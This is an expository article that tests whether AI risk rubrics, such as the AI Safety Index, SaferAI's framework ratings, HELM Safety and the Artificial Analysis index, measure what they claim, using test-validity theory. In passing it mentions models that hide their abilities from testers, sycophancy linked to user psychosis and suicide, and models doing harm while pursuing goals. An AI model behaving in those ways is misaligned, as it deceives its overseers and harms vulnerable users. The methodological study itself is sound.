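# Do AI risk rubrics measure what they claim? Testing the dimensions, weights, raters, evidence and thresholds

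## What AI risk rubrics are and what makes a score valid

People use an AI risk rubric to rate an AI company, an AI model or a particular risk. The rubric consists of dimensions, rules for scoring them and a way of combining the scores into a letter, a number or a yes-or-no decision. A dimension is an aspect that is scored separately, such as a company's governance or a model's handling of dangerous requests. Publishers also call dimensions domains, pillars or categories. Psychologists and educational testers have argued since the 1950s about whether the results of intelligence, anxiety and reading tests mean what their labels suggest. The same measurement question applies to AI risk rubrics.

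### Kinds of rubric

Company scorecards rate what developers do. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators (single items of evidence or questions) in six domains. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in each domain, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. SaferAI, a French non-profit, publishes ratings of how well companies manage risk.

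Model safety indices rate how models behave under test. HELM Safety, from Stanford University, runs language models through five benchmarks (fixed sets of test items, each with a scoring rule). According to Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, it reports one normalised mean. The testing company Artificial Analysis also publishes a Safety Index.

Severity scales apply to single events or flaws. Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to rate a software flaw from 0 to 10, according to how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage would follow. A score of 9.0 or above is "critical". Some catalogues of AI incidents grade harm on a similar scale.

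A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own safety policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, a policy might require the developer to strengthen its safeguards before releasing a model that could give a novice real help with a biological weapon. An assessment against a threshold reports only whether the model has reached it.

### The parts of a rubric

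Suppose a rubric rates AI developers on three dimensions. Each dimension has two indicators, which a rater scores from 0 to 4, and the mean of the two is the dimension score. The dimensions carry weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The weighted mean is the total, and a total of 3.0 or more earns the label "adequate". Two imaginary companies come out like this:

| Dimension (weight) | Indicators | Company A | Company B |
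|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release (50%) | range of dangers tested; access for outside testers | 4 and 4: 4.0 | 3 and 3: 3.0 |
| Protection of the model from theft (30%) | access controls; response to break-ins | 1 and 1: 1.0 | 2 and 3: 2.5 |
| Incident reporting (20%) | published procedure; record of reports | 3 and 4: 3.5 | 3 and 3: 3.0 |
| Total | | 3.0 | 2.85 |

Under the weighted mean, Company A is adequate and Company B is not. If the three dimensions have equal weight, the companies tie at 2.83 and neither is adequate. If the lowest dimension decides the score, B leads by 2.5 to 1.0. The rationale for this last rule is that a stolen model is dangerous however well its owner tested it. The ratings are the same in all three cases. The weighted mean is a form of compensatory aggregation, in which a high score on one dimension offsets a low score on another. Here, A's fours for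 testing made up for its ones for protection.

In the AI Safety Index, reviewers turn 37 indicators into six domain grades, using their own judgment to decide how much each piece of evidence counts.

The spacing between scores is also a choice. Averaging scores treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, and the Future of Life Institute makes the same assumption when it converts A, B, C, D and F into 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Few publishers defend their steps. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguish levels of severity. For 14 of these, the designers gave a principled reason for the levels. The others used the designers' own judgment or labels from a language model, or gave no reason.

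*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of how far AI systems follow ethical principles, and many came with no guidance on what threshold should change a decision. A threshold also needs a set response for when it is crossed. The Future of Life Institute faults xAI for having no procedure that links a breach of its thresholds to its decisions about deployment.

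### Constructs and the network around them

If everyone accepted some outside measure of how safe a company is, we could check a rubric by comparing its scores with that measure. Agreement between them would be criterion evidence. Most attributes that people build rubrics for have no such measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses that situation. Cronbach and Meehl used the word "construct" for the attribute a score should represent. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting the score as a measure of that construct.

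Their method was to place the construct in a "nomological network", a set of stated laws that tie it to other constructs and, at some point, to things people can observe. Researchers then test the predictions that follow from these laws. In their worked example, a psychologist proposes test X as a measure of proneness to anxiety. X correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) But that result would also fit the idea that X measures academic ambition. The psychologist then finds that X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and that patients with an anxiety diagnosis score higher than other groups. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

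Cronbach and Meehl used such results to set rough bounds on how much of the variation in a test reflects the trait it is meant to measure. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with an arithmetic test. Then at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in the creativity test reflects something other than creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, the share that does reflect creativity has a tentative lower bound of 36 per cent and an upper bound of 84 per cent. Similarly, if a publisher defines AI safety as independent of general ability, but its safety score correlates at 0.70 with general ability, then at least 49 per cent of the reliable variation in that score reflects something other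 than safety.

On this account, the publisher of an AI risk score has to state the network of relationships it expects and then try to disprove it. A score for refusing harmful requests ought to rise when a developer trains a model to refuse, fall when someone removes that training, and have little correlation with skill at mathematics. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied the correlational part of this approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. A psychologist would compare a new test with a trusted older one, but hardly anyone has validated an AI benchmark, so Desai and colleagues compared whole groups of benchmarks that share a stated target. Models' rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a benchmark for social bias, correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, which is awkward for developers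 who report a single bias score.

When a prediction fails, the fault could lie in either test or in the idea of the construct. People can also mean different things by the construct's name. If one psychologist means only open assault by "aggressiveness" and another includes suppressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. The meaning of "safety" varies at least as much. One reader takes it to mean that a model refuses to help with crimes, another that a company would halt a dangerous project, and no single validation will satisfy both.

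### From the meaning of a score to its use

Cronbach and Meehl listed construct validity alongside predictive, concurrent and content validity. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) combined all four into a single concept. He argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself. He counted ratings of institutions as scores, so his argument also applies to a company's grade.

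Messick described two threats to validity. The first is construct underrepresentation, which means that an assessment misses important parts of the construct. For example, Yu and colleagues found that 81 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed test only for known risks that the designers specified in advance, so a good result shows little about failures nobody foresaw. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, which means that scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. A poor reader can fail a test of subject knowledge because the questions are hard to read, and a musician can do well at sight-reading because the piece is familiar.

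Both have AI counterparts. A model trained on the test prompts will score too high. A company with sound internal practices may score too low if it publishes little and raters depend on public documents. If the construct is transparency, though, raters should mark the company down for publishing little. The Future of Life Institute sends companies a survey to fill gaps in the public record, but this helps only with companies that answer.

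Messick then set out six aspects of validity. Applied to an AI risk score, they become questions for its publisher:

| Aspect | What the publisher would have to answer |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the indicators cover the important parts of the construct and leave out the rest? |
| Substantive | Does a model refuse because a request is harmful, or because it contains an alarming word? |
| Structural | Does the combining rule match the way the parts combine in reality? |
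| Generalizability | Would other raters, other prompts or another month give much the same score? |
| External | Does the score agree with measures it should agree with, and differ from the others? |
| Consequential | Who gains or loses by the score, and does any of the harm come from a flaw in the measurement? |

The structural question is easy to forget. Messick complained that even a careful published validation of a test for placing students in algebra or calculus left the total score unexamined, although a total lets strength in some algebra skills offset weakness in others. The same objection applies to Company A's score of 3.0.

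In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Michael Kane (2013) asked test publishers to write out the argument that leads from a performance to a conclusion and then to a decision, and to check each step. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (Burstein and LaFlair, 2024) explains the three inferences Kane considered the minimum: scoring, generalization and extrapolation. A decision rule is added to these three.

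Suppose a model refuses 360 of 400 harmful prompts, and its developer releases it because 90 per cent is above the company's minimum of 85. The scoring inference requires that the graders identified refusals correctly. Generalization requires that another 400 prompts of the same sort would also give about 90 per cent, and extrapolation requires that the model would refuse real users' harmful requests at a similar rate. The decision rule requires that 85 per cent is a sensible minimum and that releasing models above it has acceptable consequences. If an early step fails, the argument fails even if there is good evidence for the later ones.

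A calculation by Yu and colleagues illustrates how much can depend on extrapolation. An older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8 per cent of the self-harm prompts in one benchmark and 95.1 per cent of the hate and toxicity prompts. They multiplied the share it did not refuse by how often such requests occur in a large collection of real conversations. This gave about 1 unrefused request per 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 7 for hate and toxicity, although the refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points. Even this correction assumes that the model refuses real requests at the benchmark rate, which is the assumption in doubt.

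Kane added that ambitious claims need more support than modest ones. "The model refused 90 per cent of these prompts" needs little beyond accurate grading, whereas "the model is safe" needs every step. He also held that evidence for what a score means does not justify a particular use of it. A grade could rank companies' published policies correctly and still be a poor basis for choosing a supplier. Cizek goes further in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, arguing that meaning and use are incompatible concerns that testers should never have grouped together as "validity". The disagreement is partly about vocabulary, and on either view a government that wants to buy AI systems based on a safety grade needs evidence for what the grade means and separate evidence that it is a sound basis for buying.

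### Whether the attribute has to exist

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A mercury thermometer is a valid measure of temperature because temperature exists and a rise in it makes the mercury expand. A test either meets both conditions or is not valid, so validity has no degrees. Correlation with the attribute is not enough to make a test valid. Among children, for example, shoe size correlates with vocabulary but does not measure it. Borsboom and colleagues wanted researchers to study how the attribute affects the score.

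Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers this too demanding for large language models. He argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning or morality as an inner attribute. Research on the internal workings of models has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network, which requires no claim about what exists inside the model and helps more than Messick's or Kane's approach in working out what a construct is. Networks should also be easier to build for models than for people, because a researcher can run any number of tests on one model.

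But a network needs a theory to start from. For reasoning, Freiesleben borrows one from human psychology, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which describes how reasoning relates to memory, speed and other abilities. It is hard to name an equivalent theory for a model's safety, let alone a company's.

Stewart and colleagues still applied the causal definition to a narrower attribute, the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers train models to refuse such requests through an identifiable process, so this tendency could exist and cause the models' answers. Four of HELM Safety's five datasets appear to target it. On three of them, nearly every model passed nearly every item, which left too little variation to study. On the fourth, HarmBench, a statistical model with several underlying dimensions predicted the responses far better than one with a single dimension. This is strong evidence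 that the HarmBench score combines several tendencies. If it does, it is not a valid measure of a single tendency to refuse under Borsboom and colleagues' definition.

A company grade faces an even harder test, because a single cause within each company would have to explain its whistleblower policy, benchmark results and safety research. That cause could be how seriously its leaders take safety, or simply its budget. A publisher who can't identify such a cause can defend the grade only as a summary of different things.

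### Reflective scales and formative indices

Measurement specialists have names for these two ways of understanding a total. A reflective scale is a measure whose indicators are all effects of one underlying attribute, and which should therefore rise and fall together. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) gives the usual equation:

Xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Here η is the hidden attribute, Xᵢ is the score on indicator i, λᵢ is that indicator's loading (how strongly it responds to the attribute), and εᵢ is everything else that affects the score. If all the quantities are in standard units and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between any two indicators equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, for example, imply a correlation of 0.56. Two sets of harmful prompts that both measure a model's tendency to refuse form such a scale. Models that do well on one set should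 do well on the other, and a correlation near zero would mean that at least one set does not measure that tendency.

In a formative index the indicators jointly make up the construct and need not correlate:

η = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + ζ

The w's are weights, and the last term, ζ, stands for the part of the construct that the indicators leave out. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) contrasts ζ on this point with the error term of the reflective equation. A company safety grade fits this equation better than the reflective one. Protection against theft and a whistleblower policy both belong in the grade, whether or not companies that have one tend to have the other. Removing protection against theft would change what the grade means, whereas removing one prompt out of fifty from a refusal test would change little.

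If a rubric's six dimensions correlate at 0.9 across companies, the six scores hold little more information than one. This is expected if the publisher treats the dimensions as measures of a single attribute (the reflective reading), but it is a warning sign if the publisher presents them as separate aspects of safety (the formative reading). Careful companies may be careful about everything, or raters may have formed a general impression of each company and let it influence every grade. The correlation alone cannot separate these explanations. Correlations near zero would count against the reflective reading but not the formative one. Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency can lower validity, and that correlations among items support a test only where the theory of the attribute predicts them.

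The direction of a correlation matters too. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examines a "refusal" composite of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless prompts that look harmful, so a model that refuses readily does well on the first two benchmarks and badly on the third. With the scores unadjusted, the average correlation among the three was −0.18, and averaging them cancelled part of the signal they share. The composite is incoherent as a reflective scale of refusal. It might be defensible as a formative index of good judgment about requests, since a user wants a model that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones, but the publisher would then have to drop the label "refusal" and argue for the weights.

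A formative index requires that argument because someone has to justify its weights, by reasoning or by reference to an outside result, whereas in a reflective scale the data help to settle how much each indicator should count. A publisher should record which kind of rubric it is using before the data come in. Otherwise, if the dimensions turn out not to correlate, it may be tempted to claim that the index was formative all along.

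A good fit to the reflective equation doesn't show that the attribute behind the indicators affects outcomes. *Constructed measures and causal inference* points out that the separate indicators may affect them instead. For example, a strong safety culture might explain why a company does well on both security and incident reporting, but the security itself stops a thief from copying the model.

### Reliability and validity

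Reliability is the consistency of a score across raters, occasions or samples of items. Inter-rater reliability, the form that matters most for expert grades, is the degree to which different raters give the same case the same score, usually corrected for chance agreement. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with any other variable cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so a score with a reliability of 0.64 can have a correlation of at most 0.80. High reliability does not guarantee validity, however.

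AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with software on their own. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of one set of airline-booking tasks. Graders applying the scoring rule would all have agreed on those passes, even though the passes showed nothing about skill at booking flights. Caban makes a similar point about tests in which one language model plays the customer and another serves it. Success rates shifted by up to nine percentage points with the choice of simulated customer, so graders may agree perfectly on transcripts that give a distorted picture of the agent's ability.

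Expert grades for companies can fail in the same way. Seven reviewers who read the same well-written safety framework could all agree on a B because of the quality of the document rather than what the company does. In its own July 2026 findings, the Future of Life Institute describes the stated commitments of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as an unreliable proxy for the companies' actions.

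## Checking what the dimensions cover and where they came from

A rubric's indicators should cover everything its score is meant to measure and nothing else. Test developers call this content coverage, and they can check it before scoring anything. For example, someone writing an arithmetic exam can list the operations pupils should know and sort the questions by operation. Any operation without a question is a gap in coverage, and any question that only a fluent reader can follow also tests reading.

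For an AI risk rubric, the check has four steps:

1. Write down the claim that the score is to support. "This company manages catastrophic risks well" needs different indicators from "this company's products rarely hurt their users".
2. List what the construct includes, using laws, standards, incident reports and the views of people who disagree with the publisher. It is best to do this before reading the indicators, because they will otherwise shape the list.
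3. Place each indicator beside the part of the construct that it bears on.
4. Mark the parts that have no indicator and the indicators that have no part.

One way to test a doubtful indicator is to imagine two companies that are alike in everything the claim covers and differ only on that indicator. If neither deserves a higher grade, the indicator does not belong in the rubric.

### The indicators of the AI Safety Index

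The Future of Life Institute says its index assesses how responsibly the leading AI companies build and release their most advanced systems. This is a claim about conduct, so a good grade does not mean a company's models are safe to use. The institute says its domains echo principles in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and in the G7's Hiroshima Process, a voluntary reporting scheme. The leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address existential risk, but the institute added it because prominent researchers consider planning for it urgent.

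Thirty-five of the 37 indicators come from the previous edition, of winter 2025. The two new ones cover major safety incidents and military use.

| Domain | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Risk Assessment (6) | tests for dangerous capabilities; methods for drawing out a model's full ability in those tests; controlled trials of how much a model helps people do harm; independent review of safety tests; outside testing before release; rewards for finding flaws |
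| Current Harms (9) | results on four sets of benchmarks; protection of safeguards from fine-tuning (further training by users); watermarking; user privacy; major incidents and the company's response; military use |
| Safety Frameworks (4) | risk identification; risk analysis and evaluation; risk treatment; risk governance |
| Existential Safety (4) | strategy; monitoring and control of models inside the company; technical safety research; support for outside research |
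| Governance and Accountability (4) | company structure; openness of the whistleblowing policy; quality of that policy; record with whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing (10) | publication of system prompts (a model's standing instructions); publication of intended behaviour; Hiroshima Process report; EU Code of Practice; Seoul summit commitments; answering the institute's survey; endorsing a statement on superintelligence; incident reporting; openness about extreme risks; lobbying on safety laws |

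The institute borrowed many of its indicators. The four Safety Frameworks indicators follow SaferAI's scheme, and the count of safety research papers extends a list that Zach Stein-Perlman kept at AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies. The benchmarks come from Stanford, the Center for AI Safety and the group behind TrustLLM, a test of models' trustworthiness. The institute judged the quality of whistleblowing policies by scoring 29 items, most of them taken from an international standard, an EU directive and a set of business guidelines. Borrowing gives an indicator some credibility, but the original developers chose their items for their own purposes, so somebody still has to show that the items are suitable for grading responsible conduct.

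### What the index leaves out

The institute acknowledges several gaps. One is the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on this, so the institute looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models, which is not the same as how well they protect the weights. The risk treatment indicator covers measures against theft only as part of a company's published framework, so a company with a well-written framework but weak security could score well. The institute also says that it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure.

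The institute's largest admission concerns Current Harms. One of its reviewers called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the institute agrees. It lists harms the domain misses, including psychosis and self-harm associated with AI, wrongful deaths, the erosion of users' independent thinking, effects on education, the concentration of power and environmental costs, and concludes that benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate the harm. The new incidents indicator fills part of the gap by letting reviewers read about lawsuits over suicides that involved OpenAI's chatbot and other lawsuits that named Google. Education, concentration of power and the environment still have no indicator.

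None of the four sets of benchmarks had results for Meta's model, Muse Spark, so Meta's D− for Current Harms is based on the other five indicators. Its competitors' grades could be based on all nine.

Some gaps come from how the institute chose its indicators. It looked for practices on which it could identify meaningful differences between companies. This suits a ranking, because an indicator on which every company scores the same cannot change the order. But the panel grades against absolute standards, so a practice that every company neglects should lower every grade. The institute did keep one such indicator, on controlled trials of how much a company's flagship model helps people do harm. No company had run one, and a reviewer called the omission "a big threat vector".

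The Governance and Accountability domain is narrower than its name suggests. Three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure. Independent oversight and clear ownership of risks come under Safety Frameworks. Someone who compares Anthropic's B with OpenAI's C for governance is therefore mostly comparing how the companies treat employees who raise concerns. The report's methodology chapter describes the domain in terms of openness and public messaging, nearly repeating its description of Information Sharing. The reviewers' grading sheets have a more fitting description, which is about whether a company's structure and daily operations put accountability first.

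### Indicators that may not belong

One of the ten Information Sharing indicators records whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The institute explains why most indicators matter, but for this one it says only that it reports which companies took part. One could argue for including the indicator because answering 35 detailed questions about safety is itself a form of openness.

The case against this indicator is stronger. If two companies publish the same information and one declines the survey because the institute campaigns on AI policy, it is hard to see why that company deserves a lower grade for responsible development. The institute also used the survey answers to score whistleblowing policies, and gave zero wherever it had no information, so a company that declines can lose points twice. The indicator is crude even as a record of openness, because Z.ai, a Chinese developer,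 skipped the whistleblowing section and still counts as having responded. The five companies that answered took the top five places overall. That may only be because companies with more to report are more willing to answer, but Z.ai, in fifth place, scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer, scored 0.87, so the indicator could decide their order.

Another indicator records who has endorsed the superintelligence statement of October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The institute argues that an endorsement publicly commits the signatory to restraint and strengthens precautionary norms, especially when it comes from a company's leaders.

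This indicator is relevant if responsible development includes support for a ban. But many people who want careful AI development do not want a ban, and for them the indicator measures agreement with a policy. It also fits poorly under Information Sharing, because signing a statement discloses nothing about a company's models or practices. The evidence is thin as well. Six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had. The only chief executive who had signed was Z.ai's, and that endorsement did not come with the preparations the reviewers were looking for, since Z.ai received an F for Existential Safety.

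Three more Information Sharing indicators record participation in outside schemes, which brings the total to five out of ten. These three are easier to justify, since a company that signs the EU code, for example, takes on specific duties such as reporting serious incidents within 2 to 15 days. But a signature is weak evidence of conduct. Mistral, the French developer that came last in the index, signed both the EU code and the Seoul commitments but has not published the safety framework that the Seoul signatories promised. Location also matters, as the grading sheet notes that three companies with no Hiroshima report are based outside the G7, and reviewers must decide how to treat this. The institute acknowledges that the Seoul indicator overlaps with the Safety Frameworks domain, so publishing a framework can earn credit in both.

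The mapping also shows that releasing a model's weights counts both for and against a company. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral let anyone download the weights of their best models. This counts against them under fine-tuning, because users can strip out the safeguards. It counts in their favor under user privacy, because people can run the models on their own machines, and under support for outside research, where it is treated as "de facto deep access". All three effects are real, and a formative index may include them. But the institute never states whether it considers releasing weights responsible on balance, so each reviewer has to decide that privately.

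Finally, some indicators do not fit their domain's definition. According to the grading sheet, Current Harms covers demonstrated outcomes, not commitments or processes. But watermarking is a process, and the military indicator includes a company's policies and safeguards. Moving these indicators to other domains would leave the list of 37 unchanged but could change the result, because the institute averages the domain scores.

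### How other publishers chose their dimensions

The same check gives a different result for SaferAI's rubric because its claim is narrower. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined what twelve companies had committed to do in their safety frameworks, the policies in which developers explain how they will handle catastrophic risks. They scored each framework on 65 criteria in four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. The Future of Life Institute uses the same four headings as indicators within a single domain.

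The criteria come from an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues, which combined practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking with newer ones from AI companies. One criterion is whether a company states its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths for chemical and biological risks. Others require paired thresholds, so that if a model reaches a given level of danger, the safeguards must reach a matching level of strength. If they can't, the company should pause.

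Stelling and colleagues left out research papers and the reports that companies publish with new models, although SaferAI's 2024 ratings had included them. Companies differ greatly in how much they publish, and counting everything could favour the larger ones. The AI Safety Index's count of safety papers, in which Anthropic has 46, Google DeepMind 40 and four companies none, is open to the same objection. The choice of material can change a ranking. Meta scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 on SaferAI's criteria, but AI Lab Watch, which assesses more than frameworks, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments. They consider the assessments complementary, which is reasonable as long as nobody presents the scores as competing measurements of the same thing.

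The rubric's criteria record whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could set a capability threshold too high to catch anything and still score well for having one. SaferAI, which publishes the rubric, also helped to write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates. That framework came third of the twelve, with 24 per cent. A framework written with the rubric's publisher is likely to contain what the rubric rewards, whatever the company then does.

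An older rubric tried to cover the quality that SaferAI leaves out. When Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed seven criteria and 21 indicators, only four companies had published frameworks, so there was little practice to copy. They started from what a framework has to achieve:

| What a framework has to achieve | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Keep risks acceptable, if the company follows it | credibility, robustness |
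| Be followed | feasibility, compliance, empowerment of the staff who carry it out |
| Let outsiders confirm both | transparency, external scrutiny |

These goals roughly match the three outcomes in the Seoul commitments. Under credibility, graders ask whether a clear causal path leads from the framework's rules to acceptable risk, whether evidence supports that path and whether experts find it plausible. Alaga and colleagues stress that credibility need not coincide with best practice. The ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone can formally verify its safety. A company that follows every current recommendation would then still fall short. SaferAI's checklist cannot account for that possibility.

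Higher-level criteria are vaguer. Alaga and colleagues concede that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively and that the set is probably not exhaustive. Two careful readers can usually agree on whether a framework mentions an internal audit, but they may well disagree on whether it would keep risks acceptable. Stelling and colleagues expect frameworks that do well on their 65 criteria to also do well on higher-level rubrics. If so, the checklist could replace the harder judgment, but they present this as an expectation, not a result.

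Artificial Analysis, in *Toward a safer future* (2026), gave up the most coverage to secure agreement. Its Safety Index, launched on 1 December, measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The company worked with NVIDIA, Microsoft and other partners on a taxonomy of five risk areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context.

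On the published chart, the topics not marked for later are offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Data protection, human-AI interaction and bias are left entirely for future work. There is a good argument for starting with the first four topics, because when people disagree about what a model should have done, its score partly reflects the opinions of whoever wrote the answer key.

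But a contested harm can still be serious. Sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering and agreeing with its user, is on the list for later. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute counted psychosis and suicide among the largest harms AI has caused so far, and blamed them partly on sycophancy. Disagreement doesn't explain every omission, either. Non-consensual sexual imagery is also on the list for later, though it is about as widely condemned as anything in the index.

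The index also doesn't match the concern Artificial Analysis raises when introducing it, which is recent incidents in which models did harm while persistently pursuing a goal. Testing whether a model refuses bad requests reveals little about what it does while carrying out good ones, so "refusal index" would fit the contents better than "safety index". Who picked the harms also matters, because the partners included Microsoft, NVIDIA and Naver, which all develop AI models and so have an interest in what a safety score covers. Artificial Analysis says it plans to add subtler harms and more sophisticated attacks.

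### What safety benchmarks cover

The tests that such indices combine often have narrow coverage. Yu and colleagues sorted the 210 safety benchmarks in their review using a grid from risk management, which classifies risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them from evidence.

| Kind of risk | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Aware of it and understand it | fixed prompts that try to trick a model into a harmful answer | 170 |
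| Aware of it, do not yet understand it | automated searches for new variants of a known attack | 33 |
| Understood in other research, overlooked in safety testing | failure on data unlike the training data | 5 |
| Neither | unforeseen herd behaviour among several models | 2 |

The sorting involves judgment, and the last row is slightly paradoxical, since a benchmark for a risk that nobody has thought of can only be an open search. The size of the first group is fine in itself, because a benchmark for racial slurs is supposed to test for racial slurs. But it is a problem when a publisher averages several such benchmarks and calls the result "safety", because adding more tests of known risks doesn't cover the risks in the other rows.

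A plain statement of what a benchmark leaves out would help its users, but only 72 of the 210 (34 per cent) had one. The Future of Life Institute, which provides a page of limitations, does better than most by that standard. Yu and colleagues also found that 166 benchmarks rely mainly or solely on the proportion of passes and failures. Such a score can count a rude joke and a usable recipe for nerve gas as one failure each, so it does not reflect the severity of harm.

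They recommend more open-ended searches, using programs that keep mutating prompts and outsiders who look for harms the designers would miss. They also recommend treating known weaknesses of machine learning as safety problems. Company frameworks have the same gap as the benchmarks. Stelling and colleagues gave none of the twelve companies more than 10 per cent for having a process to identify new kinds of risk.

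### Borrowing from industries with an accident record

SaferAI borrows its dimensions from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, arguing that they have managed serious risks for decades and that regulators, investors and the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies. Another advantage of a borrowed standard is that no AI company wrote it to suit itself. SaferAI calls its criteria aspirational, so it is not surprising that the median score was only 18 per cent and the highest was 34 per cent.

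The objection is that older industries learned which practices work by investigating their accidents, and AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that some AI harms could be irreversible or global, which would leave no chance to learn from the first one. They add that abilities may appear before the safeguards do, competition may favour speed over safety, and a model might hide what it can do from its testers. They conclude that AI needs more foresight than the older industries did. Alaga and colleagues likewise warn that evidence from other fields may not carry over to AI.

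The strength of this objection depends on what made a practice work in its original setting. Internal audit separates the people who check a decision from those who profit by it, and commercial pressure distorts judgment in an AI company much as it does in an airline. An audit can be useful even without a history of disasters. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and it seems fair to hold that against them.

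Campos and colleagues want companies to express their risk tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm. An engineer can estimate how often a valve fails because thousands of valves have failed. Nobody has comparable data for AI-assisted biological attacks, so a company could publish a figure that satisfies the criterion but means very little. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining their risk tolerance. That could be because they were negligent or because nobody yet knows how to do it, and the scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

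SaferAI's results offer some support for this distinction. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of its peers on every criterion would score 75 per cent for risk governance but only 39 per cent for risk analysis and evaluation. They suggest that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk may still be in development. Another of several possible explanations is that governance commitments may be easier to write down. On the present evidence, the appeal to mature industries justifies the governance criteria better than it justifies those that depend on estimating rare events.

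AI has a growing record of smaller accidents, such as privacy leaks and harm to vulnerable users. These can show which everyday safeguards fail, but they reveal less about risks that no older industry shares, such as a model that conceals its abilities. For dimensions covering these risks, publishers rely heavily on theory and expert opinion, as the Future of Life Institute did when it added Existential Safety. Alaga and colleagues rank expert opinion below empirical evidence, partly because the experts may be biased.

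## Testing whether model safety scores measure separate things

A careful reading of the indicators shows what a rubric is meant to measure, but not whether two scores with different names record different things about a model, or whether one score mixes several. For safety benchmarks, researchers can check this from the results, because many models have taken the same tests. They start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark or prompt. If the models that do well in one column also do well in all the others, one score can describe each model. If the columns form groups that rise and fall together, each group needs its own score. If the columns are unrelated, no average of them measures a single attribute.

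### Saturated benchmarks

These tests work only if the models' scores differ. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines saturation as the loss of a benchmark's ability to tell the leading models apart reliably. It applied a saturation index to 60 popular benchmarks, and 29 of them had high or very high saturation, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Age explained little of the saturation. Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5 per cent were saturated, compared with 42.9 per cent of those less than two years old, and the trend was not statistically significant.

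The problem is serious in HELM Safety. The three datasets that Stewart and colleagues could not use in their study of refusal (AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful prompts in XSTest) had average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94, compared with 0.67 on HarmBench. Differences between models on refusal in HELM Safety therefore come almost entirely from HarmBench. In another collection of results, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on Anthropic's red-teaming prompts.

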